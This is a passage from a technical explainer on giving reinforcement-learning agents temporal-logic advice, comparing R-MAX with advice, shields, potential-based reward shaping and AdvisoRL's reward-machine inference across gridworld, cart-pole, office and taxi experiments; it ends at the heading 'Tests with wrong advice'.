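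Good advice also has a limit, which the paper doesn't mention. ANH postpones the holes but doesn't remove them from the list, so an agent that trains long enough to get the theorem's guarantee has to jump into them. A four-room map has about 280 holes, and the agent can enter most of them from several sides, so it falls several hundred times for each combination of keys, doors and cookies.

A better exploration order would not fix this, because the agent cannot assume that the warning is correct. For all it knows, there may be a large reward at the bottom of a hole. If it must find the optimal policy however bad its advice is, and has no other source of information, it has to jump in to find out, even when the warning is true.

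In the grid world, the agent can repeat the test because the program returns it to the start after each fall. Brafman and Tennenholtz do not assume restarts, but they consider their results interesting mainly for environments in which every state is reachable from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that researchers present such reachability as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in problems of practical interest. A crashed robot helicopter, for example, cannot return to the air by itself. They propose that the agent explore only in ways that keep its probability of being able to get home at or above a level the user chooses. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can compute efficiently, and the agent may explore less than it safely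 could.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents that never restart. It covers agents whose behaviour is certain to approach the optimum in every environment a computer could simulate, and it assumes that the actual environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward for ever. Such an agent keeps trying everything, so with probability 1 any given event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent. The theorem doesn't apply directly to R-MAX with advice, which works in a finite environment and can stop when its list is complete. But a robot that explored in the same way, without restarts, might not survive to complete the list.

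Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the agent has no information about which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without further information. Their agent asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that both the agent's average loss relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help approach zero over time. A formula such as `always not hole` could also supply the missing information, but only if the agent is willing to act on it without checking it first.

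## The same formula as extra reward and as an enforced rule

A robot will avoid a staircase without first testing the warning only if something forces it to obey. A *shield* does this by blocking or replacing any action that could violate a formula. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same formula to two agents in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (2020). A shield enforced the formula on one agent, while the other received extra reward derived from it. They then repeated the comparison with formulas that were wrong for the environment. Their published version, *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2021), uses a newer learning algorithm and changes one experiment.

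### How a shield is built

The shield in these experiments follows the design in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre hot water tank. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds after each switch, to limit wear. Within these rules, an agent has to learn when to open the valve so that the heater uses little energy.

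The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the agent can't close it again immediately. If the agent opened it at 95 litres, up to 6 litres could flow in before it could close the valve, possibly with nothing flowing out, and the tank could overflow. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres after the valve closes before the agent may reopen it.

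A program computes these limits from two automata, one built from the formula and the other an *abstraction*, a coarse model of everything the environment might do, such as how far the water level can move in a second. The program combines them into a game in which the controller picks actions, the environment picks any result the abstraction allows, and the controller loses if the formula is violated. The game for the water tank has 602 positions. The program discards the losing positions, then keeps discarding positions where every available action might lead to a discarded one, until there are no more to discard. The remaining positions are the *winning region*, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible results lie there.

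A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if necessary. The second kind also works on an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. During learning, the designer has to decide whether the agent records a punishment for the blocked action or the reward that the replacement earned. Neither choice guarantees that the agent stops picking unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

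Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation and that it blocks an action only when, under the abstraction, allowing it could make a violation unavoidable. Both results depend on the abstraction. For example, if a burst pipe pushes 5 litres a second into the tank, more than the abstraction allows for, the shield is no longer guaranteed to prevent violations. The second result also takes the formula as given, so a shield built from a mistaken formula may block far too much, even though it blocks no more than that formula requires.

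Shields of this kind enforce only *safety formulas*, whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. `always not nail` is a safety formula, but `eventually key` is not one in a task with no fixed end, because no finite delay violates it.

### Extra reward that cancels out

Reward shaping adds reward during learning to guide the agent, and careless shaping can change what the agent learns to do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it, step back and touch it again instead of trying to win. Jiang and colleagues recall a real case in which an intuitive extra reward led an agent learning to ride a bicycle to ride in circles.

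Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra reward and found a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential is 1 when the soccer agent touches the ball and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent gets an extra reward of 0.9 when it touches the ball and −1 when it steps back. The −1 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9 and cancels the 0.9.

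The same cancellation happens along any path. Each potential is added to the total when the agent arrives in a state and subtracted when it leaves. In an endless task with bounded potentials, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. This changes every policy's total by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, however absurd the potential is. Ng and colleagues also show that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change to the reward is safe without further assumptions about the MDP. For tasks with finite episodes, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that the potential of every terminal state must be zero. Otherwise the last potential stays in the total and gives the agent a reason to prefer one ending over another.

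Jiang and colleagues work with tasks that never end, such as keeping a house clean, where the natural measure is average reward per step. Without discounting, the extra reward is just Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose a robot leaves the kitchen, goes two squares into the corridor and comes back:

| Move | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen to first corridor square | 1 | −1 | −2 |
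| first to second corridor square | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| second back to first | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| first corridor square to kitchen | −1 | 1 | +2 |

The extra rewards along a path that returns to its start add up to 0. On any other path, they add up to the last potential minus the first. If all potentials in the house lie between −10 and 1, this total is between −11 and 11. That is at most 0.011 per step in either direction over 1,000 steps, and 0.00011 over 100,000, so the extra reward doesn't change the long-run average.

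A flat bonus of 1 for every step in the kitchen would not fade in this way. It would permanently raise the average reward of a robot that never leaves the kitchen by 1, and the robot would ignore any trash elsewhere that was worth less than that.

### From a formula to a potential

Writing a potential by hand takes some knowledge of the task and its rewards. Jiang and colleagues derive it from a formula instead, using the kind of region that a shield uses. They pair each state of the MDP with a state of the formula's automaton, then compute a set W of state-action pairs. A pair (s, a) belongs to W if the agent can take action a in state s and still be certain, by choosing well afterwards, never to violate the formula. The computation needs to know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. The potential is then

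$$\Phi(s,a) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } (s,a) \in W \\ d(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where C is any constant and d is any function whose values are all below C.

For `always kitchen`, a state-action pair is in W if the robot is in the kitchen and every possible outcome of the action keeps it there. Outside W, d is minus the distance to the kitchen, plus 1 if the action brings the robot closer. C is 1.

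The formula `always human_visible` shows why the computation has to look ahead. The robot can see five squares in a straight line. It may see a person now but be in a position where no move will keep them in view if they turn into a side room. Such positions are outside W, so the potential drops before the person disappears. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier shaping method that would consider only whether the person is currently visible.

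The shaped agent and the shielded agent therefore start from much the same information. The shield removes actions outside W, whereas the shaped agent can still take them but receives less reward for doing so.

### How the agent recovers the original policy

Because this potential depends on actions as well as states, the cancellation is weaker than in the simple version. The extra reward is

$$F(s,a,s') = \Phi(s',a^*) - \Phi(s,a)$$

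where a* is the best action in s′ under the original reward. The terms cancel along a path only if the agent really does take a* next. So the extra reward leaves the long-run average of the *optimal* policy unchanged, but it can change the average of other policies.

An agent that simply maximised the shaped reward could even earn points for ignoring the advice. In one experiment, moves down and right have potential 1 and moves up and left have −1. Where the best next move is down or right, a move up earns 1 − (−1) = 2 points of extra reward, while a recommended move earns 1 − 1 = 0.

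Jiang and colleagues avoid this by not using the policy that is best under the shaped reward. In the average-reward setting, Q*(s, a) measures how much more than the long-run average the agent collects if it starts with action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Their theorem states that the values

$$\hat Q(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$$

solve a modified version of the equation that defines optimal values, with the extra reward included. An agent that has learned these values adds the potential back before choosing:

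$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\hat Q(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)\big]$$

(They call the solution unique. Strictly, adding the same constant to every value gives another solution, but this doesn't change which action is best.)

Suppose the true value of staying in the kitchen is 5 and the true value of leaving is 4.5. The potentials are 1 for staying and 0 for leaving, so the learned values are 4 and 4.5. An agent that used only the learned values would leave. Adding the potentials back restores the values to 5 and 4.5, so the agent stays.

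In practice the agent doesn't know a*, so it uses the action that currently looks best after adding the potential. This makes the whole method simpler than it first appears. Let ρ be the agent's estimate of its average reward, and write Q for the sum of Q̂ and Φ. The error that the agent corrects after each step is

$$r + \Phi(s',a^*) - \Phi(s,a) + \hat Q(s',a^*) - \rho - \hat Q(s,a) \;=\; r + Q(s',a^*) - \rho - Q(s,a)$$

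The right-hand side contains no potential and is the error that an agent without advice would correct. A shaped agent that keeps its estimates in a table therefore learns exactly as an unadvised agent would if its table started with the potentials instead of zeros. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved this kind of equivalence for the shaping of Ng and colleagues.

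The formula sets the agent's initial value estimates, and experience replaces them, so wrong advice need not do lasting damage. This holds only if the agent keeps exploring until it has corrected the estimates that start too low. If it stops sooner, the bad advice stays in its policy. Nothing in this method forces the agent to try an action that starts with a very low value, whereas R-MAX with advice works through a list of untried transitions.

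The size of the gap between C and d matters for the same reason. Jiang and colleagues write that the results are not sensitive to the exact values, but when they multiplied d by 1, 10 and 100 on one task, 100 gave the most improvement. A wide gap makes good advice more effective but bad advice slower to correct. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed target, an initial error of 2 shrinks below 1 after 7 updates, and an error of 1,000 after 66. If the agent has four moves and explores at random on one step in ten, it tries a particular bad-looking move on only 2.5% of its visits to a state. It would then need about 280 visits to correct the small error and about 2,640 to correct the large one.

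### Advice about order

As it stands, Jiang and colleagues' method does not cover "get the key before the door", because it handles only *invariant* formulas, which have the form `always P` for some condition P on the present. They note in Remark 1 that for most safety formulas the potential depends on earlier events as well as the current state and action.

Some advice depends on history, such as a warning to stay away from the door until the agent has been at the key. A step onto the door's square violates this warning only if the agent has not yet visited the key. The automaton's state records whether it has, but the final definition of W drops that state, so the same step would need two different potentials. Pairing the automaton's state with the environment's state, as for Q-learning, would solve this, but Jiang and colleagues leave history-dependent potentials to future work. "Eventually"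 formulas are a separate problem because they are not safety formulas. Methods for agents whose whole task is a formula use other kinds of shaping.

### Four formulas, right and wrong

Each experiment compares a shaped agent, a shielded agent and a baseline agent that has no advice. The formulas are right in one version of the task and wrong in another:

| Formula | Version where it is right | Version where it is wrong |
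|---|---|---|
| Always stay in the kitchen | trash appears only in the kitchen | trash also appears in part of the corridor |
| Always keep the human visible | trash appears only where the human has been | trash also appears in the corridor |
| Always keep the cart in the scoring range | the formula gives the real range, −2.4 to 2.4 | the formula gives −2 to 2 |
| Only move down or right | the grid is open | a wall blocks the way |

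With the right formula, the shaped agent never did better than the shielded agent, although both usually learned much faster than the baseline. With the wrong formula, the shielded agent missed the best policy or earned less reward, while the shaped agent still learned faster than the baseline.

In the kitchen task, the robot can move up to three squares per step, and each square that gets dirty does so at its own rate, between once every 20 steps and once every 10. Dirt also disappears with probability 0.2 per step, so a robot that arrives late gets nothing. When trash appeared only in the kitchen, the shielded robot did well from the beginning and the shaped one soon caught up. When trash appeared in the corridor too, the shield still gave the robot a head start, because the kitchen was a good place to begin, but the shaped robot learned to sweep both areas. The shielded robot never swept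 the corridor, so it received no reward there that could have contradicted the formula, and more training would not have helped.

The human in the second task wanders between the corridor and a room, and the square they occupy needs cleaning with probability 0.2 at each step. When the human was the only source of trash, the shielded agent outperformed the other two over 100,000 steps. The shaped agent didn't reach the best possible average because it kept exploring throughout, and a single exploratory move could make it lose sight of the human. This is the study's clearest case where allowing violations of a correct formula hurt performance.

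When trash also appeared in the corridor, the shielded robot followed the human into the room and missed the trash outside. In the 2020 version of the study, the shaped robot received only the advice about the human, and still learned faster than the baseline at first. In the 2021 version, it also received `always corridor`, through a second potential added to the first. The shield could not use both formulas, because no action satisfies both when the human leaves the corridor. Shaping has an advantage here, because it can combine advice that sometimes conflicts. But the shaped robot in the 2021 version had useful advice about the corridor that the shielded one lacked, so the 2020 experiment is the fairer test of a single wrong formula.

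Cart-pole is a standard control problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The agent earns 1 point per step if the cart is in the scoring range and the pole is within 12 degrees of upright. Jiang and colleagues removed the usual restarts, so the cart could wander off permanently and the agent had to swing the pole back up after a fall. In most trials, the baseline failed to solve the task in a reasonable time. Shaping and shielding both helped a lot, even though they used only a rough prediction of the cart's next position. When the range was wrongly set to ±2, the shielded agent earned less than the shaped one.

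The last result is a little surprising, because a cart with a balanced pole can presumably stay within 2 units of the centre and earn full reward. If so, the wrong range rules out only some ways of getting the pole upright or recovering it when it starts to fall. An enforced rule can then reduce reward by hindering recovery and learning, even if a perfect agent would never need to break it.

The fourth task is a 6 by 6 grid with a reward of 100 in one square. The agent starts again from a random square after reaching the reward or taking 100 steps. In the open grid, moving down or right always leads to the reward, and the shielded agent learned fastest. Jiang and colleagues then added a wall. An agent directly above the wall cannot reach the reward by moving only down and right, so a shielded agent there is stuck until the 100 steps run out.

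Even an occasional trap of this kind greatly reduces the reward per step. Suppose an ordinary trip takes 5 steps and the agent gets stuck on one start in ten. It then averages 90 points and 14.5 steps per start, or about 6.2 points per step, compared with 20 without the trap. The shaped agent avoided the problem and beat the baseline, doing about as well as an agent with a potential that Ng and colleagues designed by hand for this sort of grid. The formula is an example of outdated advice, but the agents trained in the walled grid from the start, so the experiment does not test an agent that learned the open grid before the wall appeared.

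These comparisons use average reward, which is more informative than counting how often each agent satisfies the formula, because agents can satisfy it for different reasons. When trash appears only in the kitchen, a shielded agent stays there because it has to, a shaped agent because of the advice and the trash, and the baseline because of the trash alone. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) examines this problem with an icy grid in which the agent must reach a goal, avoid holes and, if it ever visits a square labelled `act`, later visit one labelled `reset`. Two routes satisfy the formula and reach the goal in eight moves. One visits both squares and the other avoids `act`, so the rule about `reset` matters only on the first. Bacchiani tests whether the rule matters on a route by supposing that `reset` is impossible and checking whether the route would still satisfy the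 formula.

Bacchiani proves that the obvious alternative, weakening the formula and retraining to see whether the behaviour changes, can fail. The original and weakened objectives may share a perfect policy, and any difference between the trained agents may then come only from how they break ties.

### When enforcement is worth its cost

All the violations in Jiang and colleagues' experiments are harmless in themselves. A robot that leaves the kitchen loses some time at worst. Jiang and colleagues call actions outside W merely "not recommended", and they score the agents on task reward alone. Their results therefore don't show that shaping is better when a formula describes a real danger.

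An agent given the formula as extra reward learns how bad an action is by taking it, and it may keep violating the formula after training if it still explores or if the reward makes a violation worthwhile. Even one violation may be unacceptable at the top of a staircase, where the agent could fall.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on tasks where the formulas were right. In a 9 by 9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Only unshielded robots broke these rules and received negative rewards. Large penalties for unsafe actions were a poor substitute for a shield, because the unshielded robot trained with them never reached the highest reward. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*,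 an Atari game about a submarine, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score.

The shields sometimes interfered with learning. In a larger grid with a moving opponent, only one shielded robot found the best path. At each step it submitted three actions in order of preference, and received no penalty when the shield corrected it. Shielded robots that submitted a single action, or received penalties for corrections, settled on worse paths even though the formula was correct.

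Alshiekh and colleagues see the main drawback as the need for someone to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that this is unavoidable because there is no other way to know what to block. Their experiments don't cover the separate problem of a wrong formula, which their shield can't correct. Some later systems repair the shield while the agent is running.

A user can also enforce some instructions and treat others as advice. If `always not staircase` describes a real danger and `always kitchen` is a guess about where the trash will be, a shield can enforce the first while shaping rewards the agent for following the second. Both methods need a model of the possible transitions, but the agent's safety depends on that model only when a shield is used.

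### Careless and hostile advice

Jiang and colleagues left *adversarial* advice, meaning formulas written to hinder learning, to future work. But their theorem holds for any potential, so in principle a hostile formula cannot change which policy the agent recovers if the agent's values converge. The formula can still slow learning, by an amount that depends on the gap between C and d. Someone who can write only the formula cannot widen a fixed gap. But if d grows with distance, a formula that directs the agent to a remote corner of the building creates large wrong guesses almost everywhere.

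The theorem also assumes that the agent ends up with the right values, which is less certain when a neural network stores them. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when such guarantees still hold despite common features of modern systems, including rescaled rewards and reused experience. Reusing experience could cause trouble for the method of Jiang and colleagues in particular, because the extra reward depends on which next action the agent currently rates best. If that action changes, the stored extra reward is outdated unless the program recalculates it.

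The closest later evidence concerns careless or even correct advice rather than hostile advice. *RECREG* (2026), a study of shields that steer an agent back to safety, tested reward shaping with a potential based on shortest paths through the formula's automaton. The shaping made one learner's training slightly less stable, and that learner settled on a suboptimal policy. It led another learner to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. A scheme based on cycles helped both learners. These results show that an automatically generated potential can do harm in practice even when the formula contains no mistake. Ng and colleagues proved a result about which policy is best, not about whether a particular learner will find it, so these findings don't contradict their theorem.

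*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a smaller effect with rule-based advice. In a simple game level without threats, agents given no help, only reward shaping, or only prior advice such as "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" learned all three rules that the experimenters looked for. Agents given both shaping and prior advice learned only two. One missing rule is thin evidence, but it suggests that two kinds of help can conflict even if each is harmless alone.

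Another safeguard is to remove the extra reward gradually. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes PIES, which multiplies the extra reward by a coefficient that falls to zero during training. The agent then learns only from the task's own reward, so the extra reward doesn't need to come from a potential. But the agent still has the estimates it formed under the bad advice, and it needs enough exploration afterwards to correct them.

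## Advice that is dropped when experience contradicts it

R-MAX, reward shaping and shields keep a formula in place even if it is wrong, although later rewards may correct what the agent learned from it. *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) describes AdvisoRL, an algorithm that treats a formula as a claim about which behaviour can earn a reward and deletes the formula once the agent earns a reward that the formula ruled out.

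### Reward machines

AdvisoRL is meant for tasks in which the reward depends on what the agent did earlier. Its running example is an office, laid out as a grid of rooms with several marked places. The agent earns 100 if it goes to b, then d, then c. It loses 50 if it reaches c without first visiting b and then d, and it loses 10 each time it visits g. The agent's current square is therefore not enough to predict whether reaching c will earn 100 or lose 50.

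A *reward machine* can predict it. This is a deterministic automaton that outputs a reward at every step as well as moving between states. The one for the office has four states:

| State | What the agent has done | Event that leads onwards | Reward at c |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | nothing yet | b, to q1 | −50 |
| q1 | been to b | d, to q2 | −50 |
| q2 | been to b, then d | c, to q3 | 100 |
| q3 | finished | none | 0 |

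Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning Reward Machines* how QRM, a version of Q-learning, uses such a machine. The agent keeps a separate table of estimates for each state of the machine and updates all the tables at every step. Suppose the agent steps onto c in state q0 and loses 50. According to the machine, the same step would have earned 100 in q2, so the agent also updates the table for q2, using 100 as the reward. The agent can therefore learn how to reach c for the final reward before it has ever completed the sequence.

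QRM needs the reward machine in advance, and people often can't write one. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes a program that infers the machine from the agent's rewards during training. In one task, a car had to reach a destination while obeying right-of-way rules. It had to stop for exactly one time unit at intersections when on an ordinary road, and never stop at them when on a priority road. The only reward was 1 for arriving without a mistake. The agent found an optimal policy within 100,000 training steps. Two other learners, one of which kept a list of the events it had met, still earned almost no reward after two million steps.

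### What the advice means

AdvisoRL adds advice to the algorithm of Xu and colleagues. The advice consists of one or more deterministic automata, which a program can build from LTL formulas. Each automaton reads the agent's trace. If a step earns a positive reward, the automaton has to accept the trace up to and including that step. An accepted trace doesn't have to earn a reward.

In the office, `eventually b` is correct but incomplete advice. It is correct because the agent can't earn the 100 without first visiting b, and incomplete because it omits d. An agent that goes to b and then straight to c loses 50, and this doesn't contradict the advice.

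Under this definition, some sensible formulas are false. In the room with the nails, `always not nail` is a good recommendation wherever the detour is short. As AdvisoRL advice, it would mean that the agent can earn no positive reward after stepping on a nail. But an agent that steps on one nail and then reaches the door with the key still gets its +1000, so AdvisoRL would delete the formula the first time this happened. To warn the agent about nails, a user would need a second type of advice, about negative rewards, which Neider and colleagues mention but leave out of their algorithm for simplicity.

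The definition was chosen partly because it requires little effort from users, since people find it easier to rule something out than to assign it an exact number.

### Hypotheses and counterexamples

The algorithm starts with some reward machine that is compatible with the advice and then repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts for one episode, using QRM with the current machine.
2. The program compares the rewards that the agent received with those the machine predicted. If they differ, it stores the trace as a counterexample.
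3. If the agent earned a positive reward at a point where an advice automaton did not accept the trace, the program deletes that automaton.
4. If the program has stored a trace or deleted advice, it infers a new machine. This is the smallest one that reproduces the rewards in all stored traces and is compatible with all remaining advice.

The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines* (Neider, 2023) illustrate the loop without advice. Visiting A, B, C and D in that order earns a reward of 1, but going straight from A to D earns −1. The first machine has one state and always predicts 0. The trace A, B, C, D contradicts it, so the program replaces it with a machine that predicts 1 on reaching D. This machine is also wrong, which the agent can discover by going straight from A to D.

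The learner must find the smallest machine because a big enough machine could fit the stored traces by recording each one separately, and would be useless for predicting new ones. The true machine always fits the traces, and it also fits the advice if the advice is correct. In that case, the smallest machine that fits both has no more states than the true one, so counterexamples only have to eliminate a finite number of candidates.

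Finding the smallest machine is NP-complete, as Xu and colleagues note, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. AdvisoRL uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true/false variables that make a logical formula true. It first checks whether a machine with one state can fit the stored traces, then tries two states, and so on until one fits. The variables describe the machine's transitions and outputs, and the constraints ensure that the machine is deterministic and reproduces the traces.

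To include the advice, the program tracks the machine and the advice automaton together. The variable y(p, p′) is true if some sequence of labels leads the machine to state p and the automaton to state p′. The variable o(p, ℓ, r) is true if the machine outputs reward r when it reads label ℓ in state p. The key constraint is

$$y(p,p') \;\rightarrow\; \neg \bigvee_{r>0} o(p,\ell,r)$$

for every machine state p and every p′ and ℓ such that reading ℓ in p′ takes the automaton to a state that is not accepting. In words, if the machine can be in p while the automaton is in p′, and the automaton would not accept after ℓ, then the machine must not output a positive reward for ℓ in p. Because the constraint is about pairs of states, a finite number of such constraints covers every possible sequence, including those the agent has never tried.

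### Refuting "a must come first"

Suppose a user wrongly believes that the agent must go to a before it can earn anything in the office, and gives the advice `eventually a`. To keep the machines small, ignore g and let every episode end at c. Training might then go like this:

| Events in the episode | Final reward | Smallest machine that fits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| c | −50 | one state: c always earns −50 |
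| b, a, d, c | 100 | two states: c earns 100 once the agent has been to a |
| a, c | −50 | three states, for example: c earns 100 after a and then d |
| various others, all successes including a | −50 or 100 | six states: c earns 100 after b and then d, if the agent has also been to a |
| b, d, c | 100 | advice deleted; three states: c earns 100 after b and then d |

The second episode earns a reward without refuting the advice, because the agent happened to pass through a. It even makes the advice look right, since the machine now predicts that a is all the agent needs. The third episode corrects this prediction. Two states would have been enough at that point without the advice ("c earns 100 after b"), but the constraint above forbids a positive reward in any state that the machine can reach without a, so the program needs a third. The machine eventually has six states, because each of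 the three stages of the real task comes in two versions, with and without a visit to a.

In the last episode, the advice automaton is still in its start state when the agent earns a reward of 100 at c. This one trace is enough for the program to delete the advice, and the machine then shrinks to its true size.

The agent can sometimes keep part of what it has learned. In the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, which AdvisoRL builds on, a state of the new machine inherits the table of any old state that gives the same rewards for every possible future. In the best case, the three states of the new machine exactly match the three old states with a visit to a. The agent then keeps everything it learned in those states and loses only the tables for the states without such a visit.

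### What experience can refute

That last episode is hard to reach. Until the advice is dropped, the agent's best policy includes a trip to a, so following it never tests whether the trip is necessary. QRM makes this worse, because each time the agent reaches c after b, d and a and earns 100, QRM also updates the table for "b and d done, a not visited" with the reward that the *hypothesis* predicts, which the advice forces to be zero or less. The agent therefore learns to avoid going to c without visiting a, the one step that would refute the advice, without ever having tried it.

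Only random exploration can then correct the mistake. Suppose, as in the reward-shaping example, that the agent tries a particular bad-looking move 2.5% of the time. If getting from d to c without visiting a takes three such moves in a row, the agent succeeds about once in 64,000 attempts, or about once in 100 million if it takes five.

Whether wrong advice is dropped also depends on its form. The agent wanders early in training, so a successful episode may take it through most of the office. The agent has then probably visited any place the advice mentions, so its first success is likely to contradict wrong advice to avoid a place but not wrong advice to visit one.

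Experience cannot contradict advice that permits too much. For example, an automaton that accepts every trace is compatible with every reward machine. This advice excludes no machines, so it neither harms nor helps the agent. AdvisoRL can therefore leave incomplete advice in place. It needs to detect advice that rules out a real reward, but it can do so only if the agent happens to earn that reward.

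The program deletes a refuted automaton as a whole. If the user combined "b before the reward" and "a before the reward" in a single formula and one half is wrong, the program deletes the correct half too. It is therefore better to supply them separately, which the algorithm allows. Deletion is permanent and takes only one contradicting trace, so a detector that misses the visit to a could cause the program to delete correct advice. However, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for inferring reward machines from noisy traces.

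### The convergence theorem

Neider and colleagues prove that AdvisoRL almost surely (with probability 1) converges to an optimal policy in the limit, whatever the quality of the advice, if its episodes are long enough. Unlike the theorem for R-MAX with advice, this one allows random transitions. The required episode length is

$$m = \max\big\{\,2\,|M|\,(|A|+1)\,n_{\max},\;\; |M|\,(|A|+1)^2\,\big\}$$

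where |M| is the number of states in the MDP, |A| the number in the true reward machine, and n_max the number in the largest advice automaton.

Episodes need a minimum length because the agent can refute wrong advice, or a wrong machine, only with a trace that fits into one episode. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) gives the argument for wrong advice in the simpler case where every sequence of labels is possible. Consider a trace that refutes the advice, and at each step record the state of the reward machine, the state of the advice automaton and whether the last reward was positive. If the same combination occurs twice, removing the steps between the two occurrences leaves a shorter trace that still refutes the advice. The shortest refutation therefore has at most as many steps as there are combinations,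 which is 2(|A| + 1) · n_max. The extra 1 counts a state that the proof adds to the reward machine. If the environment makes some sequences impossible, the combination must also include the agent's state in the MDP, which multiplies the bound by |M|.

The bound is therefore a product, whereas the earlier bound of Xu and colleagues for learning without advice, 2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1, grows exponentially with the number of states. In their office, which has 108 squares, a task with a five-state reward machine and advice of the same size has a bound of 6,480 steps per episode for AdvisoRL and about 4 × 10³³ under the earlier formula. Xu and colleagues used episodes of only 1,000 steps in the office, and their agent still found optimal policies, so episodes as long as the bound are sufficient but not always necessary.

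The theorem sets no limit on the number of episodes the agent may need. The proof relies on the fact that the agent never stops exploring at random, so it eventually tries every trajectory up to length m, even one that comes up once in 100 million attempts. As with R-MAX, the guarantee doesn't cover rewards lost while learning, and an agent that obeyed `eventually a` for most of its training would lose some on every trip to `a`.

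### Results in the office and the taxi

In their main experiment, Neider and colleagues used a longer office task, in which the agent had to go to b, then d, then back to b, then g. Each piece of advice correctly gave the beginning of this sequence. The steps and times in the table are medians over 30 runs, and the last column is an average.

| Advice | Training steps to an optimal policy | Time spent inferring machines | Machines inferred |
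|---|---|---|---|
| none | 454,500 | 149 s | 6.1 |
| b | 307,500 | 13.9 s | 5.0 |
| b, d | 189,000 | 1.7 s | 3.2 |
| b, d, b | 144,000 | 0.7 s | 2.3 |
| b, d, b, g | 142,500 | 0.5 s | 2.0 |

Even an agent given the whole sequence as advice needed 142,500 steps, since it still had to learn how to walk the route. The agent without advice needed about 312,000 more, which suggests that it spent more than two thirds of its training finding out what the task was. Adding the final g to the advice made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the reward arrives at g, so a single success shows the agent that the sequence ends there.

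Advice cut computing time by a factor of about 300, far more than it cut training steps. The program had to infer fewer machines and inferred each one faster.

When correct advice named only the end goal, g, the program spent more time on inference than it did without advice, but the agent still needed fewer training steps. Neider and colleagues saw the program store many counterexamples in these runs, and they think that naming the goal without the steps before it may be counterproductive.

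In the second experiment, a taxi had to pick up a passenger at location A and drop them off at B. The agent's state did not include whether the passenger was on board. The propositions recorded only whether the taxi was at a location where the passenger was standing or at one where the passenger was not. Neider and colleagues tested the agent without advice and with five different sets of advice. It reached the optimal reward only with two of these sets, the full sequence of events and the single condition that the taxi must at some point be at A with no passenger standing there.

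That condition helps, though it looks trivial, because the taxi can be at an empty A only after picking the passenger up. The advice therefore forced the reward machine to have a separate state for "passenger on board", which the agent needs to decide where to drive. Without advice, the program inferred a machine that predicts a reward when the passenger is standing at B with the taxi there. This prediction is always right, so no counterexample ever makes the program search for a better machine. But the agent can't use this machine to decide whether to drive to A or to B.

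This failure doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, which assumes that the MDP's state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with an example in which pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The smallest machine that predicts the reward outputs 1 when the agent eats the cookie, but does not record which room the agent has already checked. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead look for a machine that helps predict the agent's next observation.

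Advice made the reward machine larger than the rewards alone required in both the taxi task and the office task with the wrong advice. The agent needed the extra memory in the taxi task, but in the office it only recorded whether the agent had made a pointless trip.

### Tests with wrong advice

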